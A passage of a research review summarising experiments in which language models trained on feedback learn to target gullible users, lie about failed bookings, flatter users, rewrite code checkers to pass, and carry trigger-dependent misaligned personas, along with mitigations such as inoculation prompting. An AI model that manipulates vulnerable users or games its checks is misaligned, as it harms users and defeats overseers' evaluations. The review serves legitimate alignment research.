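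In each round, the policy answered a batch of prompts and another language model rated the answers from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the policy on these, then repeated the process with the updated policy. They used 128,000 starting prompts, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 28 sub-environments such as smoking, theft and flight booking. These belonged to four types of conversation:

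| Conversation | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | To encourage harmful habits |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 12,800 | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | 8 | 25,600 | To leave out the drawbacks of a harmful choice |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | To agree with the user, however extreme the view |

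These behaviours appeared when every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth, so for therapy talk Williams and colleagues also mixed gameable users with others. Each prompt included background text about the user as the chatbot's memory. This text implied that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent and made their own decisions.

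Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of gameable users. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to everyone else. It treated two users differently when their prompts differed only in the users' character traits. The targeting of gameable users showed little sign of weakening as their share fell.

The word "gullible" might have influenced the result, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users. In one run, the background text differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the text described gameable users as gullible. The researchers suggest that a warning about gullibility may at first make a safety-trained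 model more careful.

They also removed the background text and made the two groups' opening messages hard to tell apart. The policy then struggled to distinguish the groups in one exchange but had no trouble in two. When the openings were identical, it could identify gameable users only from their replies. It still behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users, but also in 20 per cent of those with the others. The weaker cues made its targeting less accurate, so more users who had not rewarded harmful answers received them.

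### Two attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed two publicly available safety datasets into the training data. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the total. But it improved the policy's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

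To reduce exploitation, safety data would have to change what the policy does on prompts that contain the cue, which is background text about gullible users. If the safety examples lack that text, the policy can learn to behave well on those examples and still exploit the gullible users who reward it.

The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. One version asked a simple question about harm, another used a longer set of principles, a third used a five-point harm scale, and a fourth trained on the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

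For therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned from the remaining borderline cases to produce harmful responses consistently. Filtering individual responses does not remove the incentive, because gameable users still give higher ratings to any encouragement that passes the filter.

The same kinds of harmful behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But all the feedback was simulated, and the researchers wrote the cue into the prompts. They also chose situations in which harmful answers would earn approval, such as one where the booking tool always failed. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to target a small group, but not how often real feedback would create the same incentive.

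### The same users with and without the cue

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested prompts in which the cue is hidden. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to support simulated users through emotional problems, with the user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50 per cent.

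They then gave each policy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The community had judged half the posters to be at fault. The untrained model told 34 per cent of these at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming anything they did wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points.

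Training made the policy more likely to side with all posters, but no worse at judging who was at fault. The untrained model endorsed 61 per cent of posters who were not at fault and 34 per cent of those who were. The fitted trends imply that these rates rose to about 79 and 49 per cent after training in which half the posters were validation-seekers. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the increase. The endorsement rate rose 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the policy to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who made no request.

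When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, with validation-seekers still about a quarter of users, the policy learned to target them. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of posters whose stated goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault. When the stated goal was something else, it endorsed at-fault posters less often than the untrained model did, by 5 to 31 percentage points depending on the run.

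This comparison comes closest to isolating the cue's effect, because the mix of users and the reward stayed the same. It also shows that when the cue is hidden, the policy still exploits the reward, but in a milder form and with all users, including those who asked for the opposite behavior.

In the gambling example, a policy that couldn't tell users apart wouldn't change until most users wanted permission. The real policy shifted gradually and much earlier. One reason is that it rarely challenged users during training, so it was seldom rewarded for challenging those who would have welcomed it.

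Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotional reaction with a rating of the whole conversation that did not mention agreement or reveal the user's goal. When the share of validation-seekers increased from zero to half, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The rating model's input included the user's replies, so the rating probably reflected the user's satisfaction indirectly.

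In the one run that used an arbitrary label for each type of user, the model did not learn targeting. This seems to conflict with the favourite-colour result, but the model in the arbitrary-label run also settled into a different way of earning reward. It is still unclear whether a meaningless cue is generally enough to produce targeting.

### Which models learn to target

Williams and colleagues trained on the responses with the most extreme ratings from a large batch of prompts, so a rare harmful response could enter training if it scored well. Under GRPO, the reward can reinforce a harmful response only if the policy produces one in its few attempts at a single prompt. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested whether targeting still emerges under GRPO. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on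 versions of therapy talk, action advice and political questions. Half the prompts came from gameable users.

Targeting emerged, but the effect of model size depended on the type of conversation. The measure of targeting was how much more harmfully each policy treated gameable users than other users. This gap shrank with model size in therapy talk (rank correlation −0.84) but grew with size in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

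Therapy talk described vulnerable users explicitly, while the other two required the policy to infer the user's type from writing style. To find out what caused the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger model size and greater exploitation. The correlations came close to those for therapy talk only after they also described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. The researchers conclude that larger models respond more cautiously to an explicit warning but are better at noticing and exploiting a subtle cue.

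Safety training, rather than size alone, seems to have protected the larger models in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The policies' behaviour before reinforcement learning poorly predicted what they would learn. Three Qwen models started with no gap, but the 4-billion-parameter one ended with a larger gap than two smaller models.

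These models are small and fairly old, and Eshuijs and colleagues did not vary the share of gameable users. Zhang and colleagues stated users' goals only when validation-seekers made up about a quarter of users. Only the KTO experiment therefore supports the finding that a 2 per cent share is enough.

Newer assistants can respond to signs of vulnerability without training on user ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) gave 15 existing assistants a goal set by the business operating them. Across nine open models, exploitation rose by 6.7 percentage points over matched controls when a customer disclosed distress, and by 10.4 points when a customer disclosed financial strain. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception among the 15, pushing the operator's goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. The assistants were following instructions, so the results don't show that training caused the targeting.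 They do suggest that a policy may not need to learn to recognise vulnerable users before a reward can encourage it to exploit them.

### Feedback from real users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model at Meta on reactions from real users. Meta AI users could mark a response with a heart, and did so for about one in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting policies on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

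The policy with the greatest weight on hearts received 28 per cent more hearts than the baseline, but its average helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The share of its responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

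This exploitation depended on the prompt. The policy was most likely to say goodbye over and over when the user's message was unclear or contained no clear instruction. In one conversation, it kept wishing the user well in reply to gibberish. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues did not check whether the policy treated vulnerable users differently, so their study is not a replication of the targeting result. It does confirm that real feedback can be easier to exploit on some prompts than on others. An increase of about two percentage points in goodbyes would be easy to overlook in an average, even though the behaviour ruined some conversations.

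### Cues that merely accompany a behaviour

A prompt feature can also trigger a behaviour without predicting any reward. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced this to how developers assemble training data. Each dataset, or "chunk", teaches one behaviour, but its prompts often share a format or vocabulary unrelated to that behaviour. If most prompts containing the word "elucidate" come from a coding dataset, a model may learn to answer such prompts with code.

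They built two tools to study these failures. SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) searches for prompts that trigger a given failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It works from a long list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how badly it fails.

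SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. If one attribute appears in three kept prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70, its weight is 240. An attribute that appears only in a prompt with a score of 60 has a weight of 60, so SURF draws the first attribute four times as often in the next round. The search usually settles after 5 to 15 rounds. For each model and type of failure, Murray and colleagues checked 75 of the resulting prompts. The table gives the percentage that produced a failure:

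| Failure | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
| Ignoring the user's other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

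SURF looks for the worst prompts it can find, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A score of 100 means the search succeeded every time, not that the model refuses every harmless request. The tests also left out the system prompts that commercial chatbots normally use. When Murray and colleagues added Anthropic's published system prompts, failures became much rarer but did not disappear.

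The failures generally persisted across rewordings and repeated samples. Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts from several searches and sampled each new version 100 times. The average failure rate was usually in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Some failures, however, depended on the exact wording. Haiku 4.5 denied that 2 + 5 = 7 in all 20 attempts when the prompt was "Is 2+5=7?", but never when it was "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?".

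### Tracing failures in Tülu 3

The second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for the source of a failure in the training data. It first identifies what makes the response a failure, such as unnecessary code. It then finds the 1,000 descriptions of training responses that match this most closely, and counts how often each feature of the failing prompt appears in the corresponding training prompts. The most frequent feature is the likely trigger.

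Murray and colleagues applied TURF to Tülu 3, whose training data is public. In the coding example, 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with formal, elaborate vocabulary. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset. Even a rare pattern can affect the model's behaviour. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 that the research institute Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

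This match is only a correlation, so the researchers also trained models on altered data. A dataset used to train Tülu 3 to reject false assumptions includes about 250 questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also rejects true assumptions in similar questions. For example, it denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Removing these examples, or adding questions in the same format with true assumptions, made the model less likely to reject true claims. It still rejected more than 90 per cent of false ones in every version. Removing the rest of the dataset also made the model less likely to contradict users, so the examples with this wording were not the only cause.

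Another ablation concerned the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 adds to answers to two-part mathematics problems. In the original data, 93 per cent of the answers to these problems contain the phrase. A model trained on data without the phrase never used it, and with mixed data, its frequency depended on how many examples included it. The phrase slightly reduces diversity across prompts, but only for this kind of problem.

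All these patterns come from the SFT data, not from the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and the ablations did not include a full reinforcement learning stage. Murray and colleagues also compared Tülu 3's published checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The later stages strengthened some patterns and weakened others, with no clear rule, but generally did not remove them.

In one mathematics dataset, 65 per cent of the answers use a Python tool called sympy, and the prompts contain LaTeX, a mathematical typesetting code, far more often than those in the other mathematics sets. Tülu 3 can't run the tool, so it makes up the output, which is often wrong. Adding LaTeX to test problems increased its use of sympy by 50 per cent and lowered its accuracy. This pattern persisted through RLVR on mathematics, even though wrong answers earn no reward there. Perhaps that stage included few prompts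 with LaTeX, or the policy rarely tried another method on them.

### Testing on average prompts

In Tülu 3, a developer can weaken a trigger by adding examples that have the same feature but call for a different behaviour. The feature doesn't indicate what a good answer would be, so the policy can ignore it without losing reward. With gameable users, however, the cue predicts which answer will get more reward, so a policy that ignored it would get less. The developer has to change the feedback or how training uses it, because hiding the cue can spread the exploitation to all users.

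An average test score can miss targeting because the cue is rare in the test or absent from it. If 2 per cent of test prompts carry the cue and the policy behaves harmfully on all of those but no others, the overall harm rate is only 2 per cent. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 13 per cent chance of containing no prompts with the cue. If the test consists of ordinary questions without any background text, the cue never appears, however large the test is. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the policy trained with 2 per cent gameable users, and it scored about the same as the starting model.

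They recommend inspecting suspicious responses to prompts from the training distribution, which normally only the developer can do. The developer should report results separately for the users whose feedback is easiest to exploit. The test also has to measure the right behaviour. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with hidden goals, the policy endorsed at-fault posters of every kind more often, but standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change. One test counted warm replies as validation even when the replies told posters what they had done wrong.

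Incidental triggers are harder to plan for, because the reward doesn't show which prompts to separate. Their effects can also distort an average score rather than be masked by it. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in a style that Tülu 3's training data uses for extracting information from text. Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained on that data, hardly changed. A logic benchmark written in this style would therefore underestimate Tülu 3's ability.

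A developer can detect either kind of trigger, whether it is LaTeX or a description of the user as gullible, by comparing a model's responses to the same prompts with and without the suspected cue. But the developer has to guess the cue first, which can be very hard. In an experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model had learned a Hitler persona from data that included an instruction about role-play. Later, the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" was enough to bring the persona back.

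## Experiments that add instructions or labels to training prompts

In the experiments so far, the cue that triggered a behaviour either described the user or was in the training data by accident. Developers can also add a cue on purpose. If training is likely to teach the policy a bad habit, they can add text to the training prompts so that the habit becomes tied to that text, then leave the text out when people use the model. Added text may also help keep responses varied.

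### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting, the best-studied method of this kind, adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the behaviour the model should not learn. Suppose a developer has a set of well-written stories, but nearly all have a main character named Elias. Training on them would teach the model to write well and also to overuse the name. If every training prompt includes "Name the main character Elias", the model can still learn to write well, but it should be less likely to use the name when nobody asks for it.

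The size of the update helps to explain this. In SFT, an example raises a habit's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the habit. If the instruction raises the model's chance of using the name from 12 to 98 per cent, 1 − p falls from 0.88 to 0.02, which makes the update 44 times smaller. The parameters that affect every prompt then barely change, so the habit is less likely to spread to requests without the instruction.

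Two groups published the method in October 2025, each in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a similar explanation, arguing that the instruction makes the training data less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change globally. To test this, they first taught a model to answer in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training.

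Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) began with a different theory, that the instruction works by making the rewarded behaviour an act of obedience. A member of the project later rejected this theory in an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*. The revised theory is that the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen its tendency to misbehave.

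### Evidence from supervised fine-tuning

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned models on four kinds of data that each taught something useful along with something unwanted. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. The last column of the table gives the correlation between this and how well the instruction worked as inoculation:

| Training data | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
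|---|---|---|---|
| Python solutions | Mixtral Instruct | Writing code that passes only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Ratings of restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Rating a review higher if it mentions ambience | 0.90 |
| Greatest-common-divisor problems | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Replies to Reddit posts | Qwen2-7B base | Writing toxic replies | 0.69 |

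Instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly tended to prevent it better. Developers can therefore choose between candidate instructions with little compute, by measuring how strongly each one elicits the behaviour before training.

Wichers and colleagues also ran the Python experiment on the Qwen2-7B base model, training it only on solutions that exploited the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems properly than before training. They suggest that it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use C#, worked much worse.

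None of the inoculation prompts made this base model exploit the test before training, so the selection method failed here even though some of the prompts worked. The explanation based on surprise may still hold. An instruction could make the training data less surprising by raising the probability of an exploit from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the samples could still contain no exploits.

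Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. On the divisor problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely corrected the user properly on a version of the task designed to rule out shortcuts. A model may therefore agree with wrong answers less often but still fail to give the right ones.

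Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered ordinary requests in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to use capitals, but Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem.

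In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the trained model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the inoculation instruction to the Spanish half only, the model always answered in French. The effect is close to that of changing the prompt mix, because the Spanish examples remained in the training set but had almost no effect on how the model answered ordinary prompts.

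The same method reduced emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to unrelated subjects. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training prompts reduced it in models trained on insecure code, on reward exploitation and even on a dataset of unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and showed it when prompted without the instruction.

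Tan and colleagues also used inoculation against a planted trigger. They trained the model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained an odd string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. A system prompt that described the assistant as evil only when it saw "an unusual token" prevented most of the resulting misalignment. The developer therefore didn't need to know the trigger or which examples contained it. A system prompt that called the assistant evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective.

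All these results come from SFT, where the developer supplies the responses and the added instruction can't make them worse. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its responses with the instruction in the prompt, so asking for exploitation should produce more of it. If the instruction makes 98 per cent of rollouts exploit a checker that gives only pass or fail, 85 per cent of GRPO groups of eight will contain only exploits. Every response in such a group gets the same score, so the group produces no reward gradient. But if the instruction raises exploitation from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, most groups will contain both exploits and other responses. When the other responses fail, training strengthens the exploit, which could then spread to prompts without the instruction.

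### A test in reinforcement learning

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested inoculation in RLVR. The policy has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, as in one of the ModeBench tasks. It receives two Python files, one with the numbers and target and one with the code that checks the answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can solve the puzzle, change the numbers or target, or rewrite the checker to accept any answer.

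The proxy reward is 1 if the returned checker accepts the answer, and training also rewards correct formatting. The true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. The researchers did not use the true reward in ordinary training, but they calculated it for every response, so they could count exploits exactly instead of relying on a judge.

Inoculation added a few sentences to each training prompt explaining that the policy could override the checker and still pass. With this text present, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the checker in nearly 100 per cent of attempts. Exploitation almost disappeared when the researchers removed the text after training, so the policies had learned to exploit the checker mainly when the prompt mentioned the loophole.

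The added text described the loophole without directly asking the policy to use it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used more forceful wording in one of its reinforcement learning prompts, telling the policy to exploit the reward whenever it could because this would help developers find weaknesses in their training tasks.

With inoculation in Countdown-Code, the true reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell early in training and only partly recovered. This is not surprising, because a policy that overrides the checker in nearly every rollout gets little practice at the puzzle. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that inoculation also gives less protection in some other settings, citing a study where it only partly prevented reward exploitation in reinforcement learning.

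Forbidding exploitation worked worse. Khalifa and colleagues tried a mild instruction not to modify the checker and a stricter one that banned any trick and warned that cheating would invalidate the solution. Both kept exploitation below 20 per cent, but the true reward settled near 40 per cent with the mild instruction and fell to zero with the strict one. Every response that passes the checker is either a real solution or an exploit, so the policy under the strict instruction must have failed the check at least 80 per cent of the time.

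Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model used an exploit also kept exploitation below 20 per cent, and the true reward continued to improve. A developer could apply this penalty without knowing the solution to each puzzle, because every exploit in this environment changes a file in a way that a program can detect. Models trained with a larger penalty also cheated less on other coding tasks.

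### The policy before reinforcement learning

The best result in Countdown-Code came from changing the SFT data. Khalifa and colleagues had collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the checker. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2 per cent, were exploits. When the researchers removed them before SFT and repeated the same reinforcement learning, exploitation stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other method.

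With the exploits left in, the SFT models rarely cheated at first, but during reinforcement learning exploitation peaked at 80 to 90 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it exceeded 96 per cent in the final test. Without SFT, neither of these models learned to exploit the checker, and only two of the eight models did. The reinforcement learning prompts and reward were the same with and without SFT, so a prompt set that is harmless for one starting policy can produce almost total exploitation with another.

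The effect depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever exploited the checker, even after SFT on the same data. For three smaller models, the researchers kept the SFT set at 2,000 examples and varied only the share that were exploits. All three models began exploiting the checker earlier when the share was higher. In Qwen2.5-3B, exploitation levelled off at about 19 per cent when exploits made up 5 per cent of the examples, and at 45 to 52 per cent when exploits made up 10 or 20 per cent.

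SFT also affected which exploit the policy used. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the checker with a function that accepted any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained only with reinforcement learning, changed the puzzle instead. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it found a sum that came to 175 and changed the target to 175. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that SFT followed by reinforcement learning caused a form of mode collapse around one exploit. But the smaller model's exploits were just as uniform, since they all changed the target. The policy may therefore settle on one kind of exploit even without SFT, and SFT may only have influenced which kind.

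The cheating extended well beyond the puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 3 per cent of its passing solutions, compared with 38 per cent after SFT and reinforcement learning. Many of these solutions just returned the answers to the visible tests. A language model judged which solutions cheated, but its labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators.

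### When the behaviour comes back

The main objection to inoculation is that the policy may still have the unwanted behaviour and show it when a prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* tested this on the Hitler persona described in the previous section. Models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31 per cent of responses. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1 per cent of responses without a system prompt. When the researchers put the inoculation prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent.

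Inoculation therefore made the behaviour less common on ordinary prompts but more likely on others. A different inoculation prompt, which asked for an answer that a famous twentieth-century person might give, worked better. It suppressed the persona in every training run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

Tan and colleagues had noticed that "You write insecure code" could bring out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* found that harmless prompts could do the same. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did so.

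The danger seems smaller when a model trains on its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model wrote the false answers, restoring the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 wrote them itself, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt had no effect. In a related test, however, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

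Including reasoning in the training responses may also help. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4 per cent of the time after training on responses without reasoning, and 3.1 per cent after training on responses with it. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a false answer, so it may have acted as a longer inoculation prompt. These differences could help explain why Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in its own reinforcement learning. But *Conditional misalignment* used only SFT, so it is still unclear how often triggers persist after full reinforcement learning.

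Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raise a related objection. They found that a fixed prompt can also stop a trained behaviour from appearing elsewhere, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the behaviour. In this effect, which they call conditionalization, the model learns to show the behaviour when the prompt is present and stops showing it when the prompt is removed. Conditionalization can remove useful behaviour too, which might explain why GPT-4.1 used fewer capitals after inoculation against Spanish.

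Varying the wording of the instruction should make it harder for the model to rely on one piece of text. Riché and Warncke found that this reduced conditionalization and sometimes restored the useful behaviour, but often made inoculation much less effective against the unwanted behaviour. They could not determine how much of inoculation's usual benefit comes from conditionalization, because this depended heavily on the set-up.

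Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation, because the meaning of the prompt clearly matters. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse, and Tan and colleagues got no protection from a prompt that resembled a successful one but didn't mention the fault in the code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* compared inoculation with placebo prompts in three models of 6.9 billion parameters. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent, and prompts that described the unwanted trait did better than the placebos. Some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which is hard to explain if the prompt merely hides the behaviour.

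The insecure-code models still wrote insecure code without the training prompt, which is further evidence against a purely conditional effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the training examples taught insecure code directly, while the broader misalignment was a side effect, and conditionalization may weaken side effects before it weakens directly trained behavior.

The Countdown-Code result fits both explanations. A policy that cheats only when told about the loophole may have learned little about cheating in general, or it may cheat again whenever a prompt looks similar. Khalifa and colleagues describe the behaviour as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized". A user request such as "test.py has a loophole, please close it" might be close to the policy's training prompt. A useful test would include requests like this and a control run trained with an irrelevant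 sentence in place of the loophole description.

Developers could also make the trigger less likely to occur by chance. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* uses an invented word as the label for the unwanted behaviour. It also describes adding a password to the instruction, so that after release the developer can block prompts containing the password.

### Labels that describe the evaluator

A prompt that reveals which users give easily exploited feedback helps the policy target them. A developer can use the same kind of information to reduce exploitation, by labelling each training prompt with its evaluator's weakness and then describing a stricter evaluator when people use the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two small experiments.

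One experiment used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to check a user's answer to a simple addition problem. If the answer was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing with it earned s. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label in the prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility. If those values were equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a policy without labels would have no reason to correct wrong answers. With labels, it would earn more by correcting them when s was below 1 and agreeing with them when s was above 1.

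After training, the researchers set the label to zero suggestibility, which the policy had never seen. The table gives the averages over nine runs of each method:

| Training | Wrongly agreed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The shuffled labels show that adding just any text would not have helped. But the method was unreliable, because three of the nine runs with correct labels produced models about as sycophantic as the original. The reward was also artificial. A developer usually doesn't know exactly how suggestible each evaluator is, and the policy can only learn what the label means if the label is accurate.

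The other experiment used SFT on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. When asked for an unbiased response, the model trained with labels was even-handed 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for one trained without them. The original model scored 82.0 per cent, so labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data. The language model that scored the responses came from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles.

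### The effect of the chat template

If a model can learn to associate a behaviour with a fixed piece of text, it may do the same with the chat template, which appears in nearly every prompt a chat model trains on. *The Price of Format* (2025) compared a full chat template with a minimal, natural prompt. The researchers kept each model's SFT data the same and changed only the format at inference. Responses were significantly less varied with the full template for every model and type of task they tested. The gap appeared at every size of Qwen3.

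This shows that the template can reduce variety in the outputs, but not that training with the template caused the loss. The template also tells the model to act as an assistant, and assistants may write more uniformly than the range of authors a model might otherwise imitate. To separate these possibilities, a developer would have to train one policy with a fixed template and another with several templates, then test both on the same formats. If the collapse depends on the template, ordinary chatbot users will always encounter it, because their messages reach the model inside that template.

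### Labels that keep responses varied

A developer could instead vary the added text to preserve different kinds of response. One proposal is to identify a human rater in each training prompt and use that rater's preferences as the reward. Ordinary RLHF exaggerates majority preferences, so if 60 of 100 raters prefer the Elias story to the ghost story, the ghost story can almost disappear. With rater labels, the policy could learn to write the Elias story for those 60 raters and the ghost story for the other 40. A user who picked labels at random would then get the Elias story about 60% of the time and the ghost story about 40%, even if the policy always wrote the same story for a given rater.

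The proposal also includes labels for raters who don't exist. Suppose each of the 100 raters is asked for a random number between 1 and 10. A model that learns to imitate them can't have memorised an answer for rater 101, so it does best by spreading its choices as the real raters did. Maximising reward wouldn't preserve this spread. If 12 of the 100 raters chose 7 and fewer chose any other number, a policy rewarded for matching rater 101 should answer 7 every time. The labels would then preserve variety only across raters whose preferences the reward model had learned to distinguish.

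*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained a policy with simpler labels, using a method called MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment). The policy writes six responses to each request, each under a system prompt that contains only an initially meaningless label, such as "You are role 1" or "You are role 2". GRPO then compares the six responses as one group, with one reward for quality and another for differing from the rest.

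The diversity reward for a response depends on its nearest neighbour among the other five:

d = (1 − s_max)/2

where s_max is its highest embedding similarity to any of them. If five roles write nearly the same story about Elias and the sixth writes a ghost story, only the ghost story gets a substantial bonus. An average distance would also give the five copies some credit for differing from the ghost story.

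To stop the policy from earning this bonus with nonsense, MoDA gives it only to responses above a minimum quality. Before training, the researchers score five responses to each prompt from the starting model. The threshold is

τ = s_min + α · (s_max − s_mean)

where the three values of s are now the lowest, highest and average of those quality scores, and α sets how demanding the test is. If the scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, a response needs a score of at least 3.5. Further penalties discourage excessive length, formatting tricks and switching languages. Without the language penalty, the policy sometimes mixed languages to appear more diverse, and quality fell.

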